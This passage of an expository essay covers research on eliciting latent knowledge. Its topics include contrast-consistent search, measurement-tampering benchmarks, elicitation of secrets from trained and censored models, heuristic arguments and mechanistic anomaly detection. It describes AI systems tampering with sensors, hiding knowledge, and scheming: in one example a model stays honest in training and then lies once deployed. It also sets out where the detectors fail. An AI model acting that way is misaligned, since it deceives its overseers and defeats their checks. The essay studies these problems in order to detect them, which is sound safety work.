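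Outside ARC, researchers began to test the problem on real language models. In late 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a model's knowledge without using any human answers. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and records the model's activations for each. A probe, here a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, gives the probability $p$ that a statement is true. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

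$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe for giving both statements 50% instead of favoring one.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models, one of which they left out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets. On average, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80%.

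A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from other features. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, coded as 1 or 0, setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many CCS probes learned to detect which word had been added, and accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned what Alice thought of the film. This is close to ARC's fear of the human simulator, since a person's beliefs about a statement and its opposite can be consistent and still wrong. They expected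 more sophisticated methods of this kind to have trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's too.

A probe can do better if it has some correct labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In one dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

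Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method closed about three quarters of the gap between them. CCS closed 54% of this gap, but only 15% when its training data included Bob's hard questions, which it should have been able to use because it needs no labels.

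Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output.

### A diamond in a Python list

Redwood Research made a version of ARC's vault in code for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues. The vault is a Python list, and the diamond is an object in it. Short pieces of code act as a robber and a protector. Three measurements then check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". The code can pass all three checks without the diamond by leaving a hard rock in the vault and rewriting the functions that report the other two properties.

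A language model learns to predict the measurements. Researchers then try to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond is really there, using 5,000 examples without tampering and 20,000 in which the measurements may be false. Several methods beat simple baselines on this dataset, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. They also beat the baselines on two of the other three datasets, but fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. No method made much progress on the last dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

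One of the better methods looks for cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tried to tamper with them and partly failed. It learns signs of tampering from these cases, then checks for those signs in cases where all the measurements look good. ARC's contest rules described a situation where this method could fail because successful tampering has nothing humanly recognizable in common with the tampering people can detect.

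### Secrets and censorship

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, and recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its internals. Their larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added models that followed a hidden instruction or knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

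The most effective methods were simple. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, a smaller model identified the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings, but it had more difficulty in the third, where the secret was a word. Methods that read activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally.

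In an earlier draft, those methods had looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, so the secret had left unusually strong traces in the activations. They also warned that secrets that arise during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models with secrets planted for the experiment. The models often gave false answers but sometimes true ones, which suggests that they knew the facts. On 90 test questions, the most reliable ways to get more true answers were dropping the usual chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and training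 it on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

The strongest of these also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers. Asking a model to judge its own answers caught falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model did.

Other recent work comes closer to building ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models could recover facts that weren't in the text the other model had read, including secret words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what it knows.

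These reporters also have faults. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that oracles tend to overstate their confidence in their answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it is supposed to reveal. As of 2026, researchers can often extract a fact that a model withholds, but no method does so reliably.

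### What these experiments can settle

A better score wouldn't meet ARC's standard, because an experiment tests only a few of the models that training might produce. Researchers also need to know the right answers to score a method, but ELK is most worrying when nobody can check the answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test questions that human experts can't answer. Their "hard" sums merely have larger numbers than the easy ones.

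The negative results aren't conclusive either. The banana experiment shows that one kind of consistency isn't enough to identify knowledge, but probes given some correct labels did better on other tasks. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues establishes only that a useless probe can reach the lowest possible loss. Whether training finds that probe depends on the model, the data and the search.

Still, there are good reasons to give experiments more weight than ARC's verdict. A developer has to decide what to do with a particular model, and a counterexample doesn't show how likely it is to occur. An imperfect detector can also help a lot if its mistakes are independent of people's. If reviewers miss 10% of a model's lies and a detector independently misses 10%, together they miss 1%. The experiments also provide evidence about the assumption behind many of ARC's counterexamples, that translation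 is much harder than simulating a person. In the quirky models, a weighted sum of activations was often enough to recover the truth.

The counterargument is that these models learned from human writing and were tested on things people already have words for, such as sums, film reviews and historical events. Translating between a model's concepts and people's should be easy in those cases, so success is weak evidence about models whose concepts people don't share.

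For current models, the experiments are the better guide, but it is much less clear how far to extrapolate from them. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the truth in more capable models, which is encouraging. However, their largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and in ARC's Game of Life example, honest translation loses out only at large sizes.

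## 2022–2024: formalizing arguments that fall short of proof

At the end of its report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC hoped that developers could recognize an honest reporter by *why* its answers are consistent. During 2022 ARC began to ask why a model makes the predictions it does. Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. It usually does this by predicting that someone will stand there and calculating how light will reflect off the person's face. One day it might predict the same footage because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. A developer who could explain the usual predictions could check whether the explanation also covers the new one, without asking the model anything.

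The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* splits this plan into three problems: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a particular output has the usual explanation. The third is the basis of mechanistic anomaly detection. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, they discussed using a formal theory of heuristic reasoning to define "anomaly" mathematically.

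ARC expected the search for explanations to be the riskiest part. It argued that once there is a formal definition, finding explanations becomes a search with a measurable goal, which a computer can carry out. This was its answer to the objection that the plan just moves the whole difficulty of alignment into finding explanations. The search might still prove too hard, but much of the traditional difficulty in alignment was that nobody could say precisely what to look for. People also don't have to understand the explanations. ARC could imagine one with 175 billion parameters for why GPT-3, a language model of that size, tends to use "happy" and "smile" together.

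### Between sampling and proof

Developers mostly learn about a network by running it on examples. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) acknowledge that this can be very convincing. If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than an informal argument would be, because an argument may overlook something. But the examples may not resemble the inputs the network receives later, and a behaviour that occurs with probability $p$ takes roughly $1/p$ samples to observe.

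Sampling also doesn't explain its results. If someone scrambled the program's code until it was unreadable, the samples would come out the same. Christiano and colleagues call this reasoning inductive, since it infers from some outputs what the others will be. They wanted deductive estimates, which are worked out from the program's definition. Suppose a sum has $2^{256}$ terms, and someone calculates a thousand of them and gets 7 each time. An inductive reasoner would conclude that the average term is about 7, while a deductive estimator would change only the estimates for those thousand terms. Christiano and colleagues couldn't define this distinction formally. Banning randomness wouldn't capture it, because a program can choose its samples by a fixed rule that looks random.

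A proof does work forwards from the definition. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of several numbers. They then wrote different proofs that each guaranteed a minimum accuracy for the network. A proof that checks every input gives the highest guarantee but is extremely long, while proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure guarantee higher accuracy for their length. ARC took this as a sign that a short proof captures something about why the network works. But as the proofs got shorter, the accuracy they guaranteed fell.

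The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes the loss to incidental interactions. Someone proving a claim about a network has to allow for every way one part might affect another, and assume the worst about any effect they can't calculate. For example, one image network has a curve-detecting neuron that feeds another curve detector in a later layer. Proving that the later neuron responds to curves would require ruling out a hidden neuron that cancels the earlier one's effect. Even in pure mathematics, it is often impractical to prove that there is no hidden structure. The digits of π look random, so about a tenth of them should be zeros, but mathematicians had no prospect of proving it.

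ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, which gives a best estimate without proving it. The estimate assumes there is no hidden structure, and changes if someone points some out. For the transformer that finds the largest number, a heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

Heuristic arguments are a surprising choice for an organization that insists on worst-case solutions. They can be wrong if a network contains structure that nobody has noticed, and dangerous behaviour might depend on such structure. ARC hoped to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure rather than by allowing for any structure that might exist, so the worst-case guarantee would have to come from the search.

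### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If you know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, you multiply their probabilities. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$, the full relationship is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero until there is a reason not to.

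Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent fair bits, and the quantity to estimate is the probability that "($a$ or $b$) and ($a$ or $c$)" is true. Each bracket is true three quarters of the time, so the default estimate is $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. Someone then points out that both brackets contain $a$. Changing $a$ from 0 to 1 raises each bracket's chance of being true by 0.5, and a fair bit has a variance of 0.25, so the covariance between the brackets is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. Adding this gives a revised estimate of 0.625, which is exactly right because the statement is true whenever $a$ is 1 and in a quarter of the other cases.

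Christiano and colleagues' model case is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody had proved it when they wrote in 2022. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, there should be about

$$\frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}$$

twin primes up to $N$. This grows without limit, so the argument gives the conjecture a probability of 1. The known corrections change the number but not the conclusion. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on works the other way, and the net effect is an increase of about 30%.

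The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many primes $x$ for which $x+1$ is prime. That claim is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the numbers are related in a way nobody has noticed.

Fermat's last theorem shows how an estimate can change over a series of arguments. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues pretend not to know this and estimate the chance of a solution for $n = 4$:

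| Argument added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Fourth powers are rare, and nothing connects them with sums of two fourth powers | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with $a = 6$ and $b$ no larger | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so they aren't independent | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only certain remainders when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

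The last two corrections are sensible, but they move the estimate away from the truth.

For $n = 3$, the method at first does much worse. It gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist and an estimate of about three among numbers up to a million, but there are none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0 once someone notices this.

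Christiano and colleagues thought such reversals were unusual. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal rules to stop them from arguing convincingly for something false.

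### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and reports whether the proof settles the statement. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and always returns a best guess, $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so its guess is only as good as the arguments it receives. They asked for six properties:

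1. The estimate of a plain constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up. For example, the estimate of $2X + 3Y$ is twice the estimate of $X$ plus three times the estimate of $Y$.
3. The estimator respects proofs. If someone proves that $Y$ can't be negative and supplies the proof as an argument, no further argument can make the estimate negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
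5. Neither repeating arguments nor rearranging them changes it.
6. If no argument connects $X$ and $Y$, then $\mathbb{G}(XY \mid \Pi) = \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi)\,\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are bits defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything useful about them. A sensible estimate of the probability that both are 1 is a quarter. But all anyone can prove about the product $AB$ is that it lies between 0 and 1, so the candidate returns a half. It also returns a half for each of the other three combinations, so the four estimates add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination must occur.

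ARC was still looking for counterexamples, but these were easier to agree on than Christiano's earlier failure stories because anyone could check the arithmetic without having to judge whether the case was plausible.

Christiano and colleagues left one attractive property off the list, that more arguments should always improve an estimate. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be 1 or −1, with no reason to favour either. The default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this by choosing which arguments to present.

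Letting two opponents choose the arguments doesn't solve the problem. In one infinite sum, for example, the $x$th term is $2/x^s$ with probability one third and $-1/x^s$ with probability two thirds, where $s$ is between a half and 1. The sum almost surely has a finite value. But suppose one debater calculates positive terms and the other calculates negative ones. The positive terms are rarer but larger, so the estimate grows without limit as the debate continues. Christiano and colleagues thought that only badly behaved quantities had this problem. They wrote that if it could affect any quantity, it would call the whole project into question.

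### Passing estimates through a circuit

A neural network is a long calculation, so one way to estimate its output is to estimate each intermediate value in turn. Christiano and colleagues tried this on circuits that add and multiply random inputs. The simplest method, mean propagation, tracks only the average of each value, adding averages where the circuit adds and multiplying them where it multiplies. If $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the method estimates the average of $z^2$ as $0 \times 0 = 0$, but the true average is 1.

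Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of values vary together. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of value $x_i$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ for its covariance with $x_j$. When the circuit multiplies $x_i$ by $x_j$ to get $x_k$, the new mean is

$$\mu_k = \mu_i\mu_j + \sigma_{ij}$$

which gives the right answer for $z^2$. The method also needs the covariance of $x_k$ with every earlier value $x_\ell$, and this depends on how three values vary together. It guesses that they jointly follow a normal distribution, which gives

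$$\sigma_{k\ell} = \mu_i\sigma_{j\ell} + \mu_j\sigma_{i\ell}$$

Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups. The joint cumulant of several quantities measures the part of their relationship that smaller groups don't account for. For one quantity it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\kappa_{XYZ} = \mathbb{E}\big[(X - \mu_X)(Y - \mu_Y)(Z - \mu_Z)\big]$$

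Cumulant propagation tracks some cumulants and presumes that the rest are zero. A circuit with a thousand values has about half a million pairs and over 160 million groups of three, so tracking a cumulant for each soon becomes impractical. An argument in this system is therefore a list of the cumulants worth tracking. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking more of them kept improving the estimates in practice, though they didn't publish the experiments.

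This estimator has all the properties they wanted except respect for proofs. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, as is that of $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has tracked the covariance of $X$ and $Z$. The estimator sets it to zero and calculates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2$$

A square can't be negative, so neither can its average. A good repair here is to estimate the covariance of $X$ and $Z$. If each is closely tied to $Y$, they are probably tied to each other, and a natural guess for their covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which changes the estimate to 0.42. For covariances, repairs like this require only moderately more computation. The same failure occurs with higher cumulants, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for those that avoided an exponential increase in computation.

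They considered replacing every negative estimate with zero, but this would discard what the calculation had found and return the lowest possible value. It could also stop estimates from adding up. Ignoring the covariances would discard evidence too. Arithmetic shows that cumulant propagation fails, but rejecting these fixes takes some judgement about what a reasonable estimate looks like.

The same judgement affects how to test an estimator. Anyone could pass a fixed list of test problems by writing the answers into the program, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large set of examples private.

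### Counting surprises

Even a valid argument can be a poor explanation. Suppose a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Checking every combination proves this but leaves it as mysterious as before, because each check succeeds for no apparent reason. In its 2024 post, ARC proposed a way to measure such things, which it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and

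$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of an explanation counts how often it just happens to work out. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total.

ARC's example is a circuit of this kind, in which two halves receive the same eight inputs and a final gate combines their results. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Three observations bring this down:

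| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so specifying that gate takes just one bit and makes all those TRUE outputs much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, but this raises the chance of TRUE only to about 78%, so by itself the pattern hardly justifies the extra bits. Matching the seven pairs of AND and OR gates takes another seven bits and completes the explanation, because one half is then the exact negation of the other and the OR of the two is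 always TRUE.

ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding a negated copy, so there was no reason to expect a better explanation. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but for other circuits it may not be. If the circuit were a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best anyone could do might be to treat its output as random.

The method also covers networks that have only memorized facts. A table of those facts is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. If the network has learned a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule may well have a lower total than the table.

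ARC wanted to automate the search for explanations. A program would start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable numbers, then use gradient descent to reduce the explanation's total surprise while the network trains. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation, a formal account of the network's behaviour that no human needs to read. Training the explanation and the network together might also help the explanation account for any backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

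Neither part of the total is easy to calculate for a large network. Working out the remaining surprise requires an estimator that gives sensible probabilities, and ARC still didn't have one.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Neyman had found an estimator for logic circuits whose estimates were additive and consistent with proofs, but arguments that carried no information could still change its answers. Those two properties therefore weren't enough to pick out a good estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed the further requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now.

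Their example adds up the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty, it reaches the true total of 78. At the start the estimator had no reason to expect a fall, so its best guess about its own later estimate should also have been 90. In general, if $\Pi'$ is part of a larger set of arguments $\Pi$,

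$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

The law of iterated expectations is a similar rule for averages in probability theory. A stronger version of the property also requires that the estimator's error not be predictable from its estimates of other quantities.

This property has two problems. An estimator could satisfy it by recognizing questions about itself and giving the required answer, without getting better at other questions. The property also gives little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

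Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version, which they call accuracy. It asks that the errors average out over a known collection of problems:

$$\mathbb{E}_Y\big[(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0$$

Here $X$ is a simpler estimate of $Y$ that the estimator is supposed to take into account. If the average weren't zero, adding a multiple of $X$ would improve the result. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several estimates, has this property automatically.

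They tested the idea on the average product of many related normal variables. Finding the right weights for just two estimates is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which no fast method is known. This rules out only exact weighted sums, but they conjectured that more complicated combinations wouldn't help. Sampling can find approximate weights, but it may take exponentially long when the estimates overlap almost completely.

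Their other test was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, you choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and add up the results for every possible choice. For a grid with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. Three shortcuts give rough estimates:

- Multiplying the row totals, 3 and 7, and halving the result gives 10.5. The halving is there because only half the ways to pick one entry from each row use both columns.
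- Doing the same with the column totals, 4 and 6, gives 12.
- Using only the average entry, 2.5, gives $2 \times 2.5^2 = 12.5$.

Regression can combine such estimates accurately over a collection of random grids, but it sometimes gives an impossible answer. In a three-by-three grid with one 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both zero, and the estimate from the average entry is slightly positive. Regression gives this last estimate a negative weight, so the combined estimate is below zero even though no entry is negative.

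For grids without negative entries, a more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate from the average entry. This is the same as starting from the average entry and correcting once for the rows and once for the columns. For the two-by-two grid it gives $10.5 \times 12 / 12.5 = 10.08$, very close to the true value. The result can't be negative, but the estimator fails the test of accuracy. Christiano and colleagues kept their intuition about this estimator and gave up accuracy as the standard. They also disliked having to choose a collection of problems to average over, because the choice seemed arbitrary.

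ARC's researchers still thought some formal property might single out good estimators, but they had no satisfactory candidate for that property. From 2025, the matching sampling principle gave ARC a more measurable standard, based on whether an estimator can do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

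## 2022–2024: detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons

ARC wanted formal explanations largely for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. By then ARC had moved almost entirely to this approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Ordinary anomaly detection is meant to detect unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to detect unusual processing. MAD should flag a model that processes a routine input in an unusual way, but not one that processes an unusual input as it normally would.

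### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

Christiano goes back to the SmartVault, where a model predicts what the cameras will show. His method has four steps:

1. Developers collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. A computer searches for an explanation, $\pi$, of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in those situations.
3. The model predicts that a new plan will also leave a diamond on camera.
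4. The computer checks whether $\pi$ accounts for this prediction too. If it doesn't, the developers treat the plan as suspect.

The prediction needs explaining because it is so specific. An image of a diamond is a complicated pattern of millions of pixels, and it has to be consistent across several cameras and from one moment to the next. The explanation has to start from the model's weights and the kind of input it receives, because the fact that training made the model match reality doesn't help with a new case. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.

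If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same only because the robber built the fake to match, so $\pi$ no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if someone alters the camera, because light from the vault no longer produces the picture. Christiano thinks $\pi$ fails even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back.

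People only have to supply clean examples. The computer then compares how the model works on a given input with how it works on those examples. Nobody has to find the part of the model that stands for "diamond" or "robber", or train a reporter to translate it.

Ramana Kumar, who had also commented on the ELK report, doubted that this was enough. The model's apparent object permanence might be a group of circuits that only behaves that way in training. On a new input, the same circuits could predict a diamond for the same reason even though the diamond was gone. Christiano was willing to assume that the model's concepts were as alien as possible, but he couldn't turn this into a concrete case. He wanted to know what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed.

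Christiano hoped that the method would also catch deceptive alignment. For example, a model that wants paperclips might predict videos accurately in training because it needs to survive, then give false predictions once deployed to help a robot rebellion. One reader objected that the deceptive reasoning was also present in training, so it belongs to the usual explanation. Christiano replied that in training the model always answers "yes" to the question "should I tell the truth?" An explanation that replaced this step with a fixed "yes" would account for the training behaviour just as well, but not for the later lie.

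### Leaving out rare reasons

A real model may have thousands of reasons for predicting a diamond, and the full explanation may include tampering, because the model gives it some small probability even in training. Suppose there are $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a diamond on camera with probability $p_k$. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the training set carefully enough to believe that the bad ones make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. They call a set of reasons $S$ plausibly good if

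$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The computer flags a new case if some plausibly good set of reasons fails to account for it. For example, suppose three reasons make up 90%, 9.99% and 0.01% of the total, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. A set can omit the rarest reason because the other two cover 99.99%, so the computer flags any case that depends on the rarest. Omitting either of the others would remove far more than 0.1%.

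The test can raise false alarms even in familiar situations. If a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the explanation can leave out any one of them, so each looks as suspicious as tampering. Christiano considered this manageable, for instance by making $\varepsilon$ smaller. The test also requires that leaving out part of an explanation be like dropping a term from a sum, which is harder to ensure. If the computer could pick out individual cases at will, it could always find a plausibly good explanation that left out the new case.

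### Harmless novelty

The more serious false alarms come from new situations. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the diamond stayed on camera because nobody touched it. If the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, so the test may flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera.

A commenter, Vaniver, thought that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure a patient for the normal reason if there has never been a cure. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't have to *be* healthy for the normal reason.

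To separate the two, he suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond being there. On a new input, the computer looks for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading but for as little as possible of the agreement between them:

- **Clever defence:** To account for the readings, the explanation has to say that the defence kept the diamond safe. It already has to say that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because that is what happened in training. It therefore explains the agreement, and there is no alarm.
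- **Tampering:** The explanation can say that the robber altered the camera and that the robber altered the plate, without saying that this makes them agree. The agreement goes unexplained, which raises an alarm.

ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, later criticized its agenda in a series of posts that ARC announced on its own blog. He imagined a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that shoots them down with its own. He found it hard to believe that any test would accept this defense as the usual reason and still reject tampering. He expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He wasn't sure this disagreement meant anything, because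 nobody had a working algorithm.

By then ARC had also suggested that tampering leaves contradictions if it is only half done. Suppose someone deletes half of the AI's actions. If the AI was defending the vault honestly, the diamond may disappear, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the AI was tampering, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault.

Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several problems. An AI could hire people to tamper, and half of that plan might produce no tampering. ARC hoped to delete parts of the *explanation* instead, such as the claim that the hired people will alter the second camera. But an honest defence also depends on facts like the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi had no idea what deleting one of those would do to the predicted footage. The test could also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber attacks every camera and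 the AI defends them all, deleting half of the defence leaves cameras with conflicting footage. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

He also questioned the use of MAD against deception. A schemer always does whatever helps it gain power, so it may betray its makers for the same reason it obeyed them before. Christiano's fixed "yes" answers this objection if the decision to be honest is a separate step that an explanation can replace. If the same planning produces every action, it is less clear what to replace.

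ARC often studied an easier problem in which what counts as an anomaly is clear. A trusted model produces answers slowly, and an untrusted one produces nearly the same answers much faster. The task is to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model. Matolcsi was pessimistic even about this. For example, the slow model might search every possible continuation of a chess game, while the fast one is a neural network. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

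In reply, one ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that seemed most serious, and reported that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them. The researcher put more weight on a nearer goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that works for neural networks, and expected it to be useful even if the plans for MAD changed. That order of work is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection.

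### When two reasons count as different

MAD also assumes that a computer can tell the reasons apart. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looked for a case where it couldn't, and the closest he found was a test for prime numbers. To test $n$, choose a random number $a$ and check whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Primes always pass this test, which is named after Fermat. So do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, by what looks like coincidence. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes for every $a$ because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

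Suppose an AI can check for primes only with this test, and it searches for a prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to smiling faces on camera could return tampering if the AI's predictor could not distinguish tampering from people actually being happy. Christiano found this situation extremely weird, since the AI could disempower humanity without knowing it, but he still wanted to rule it out.

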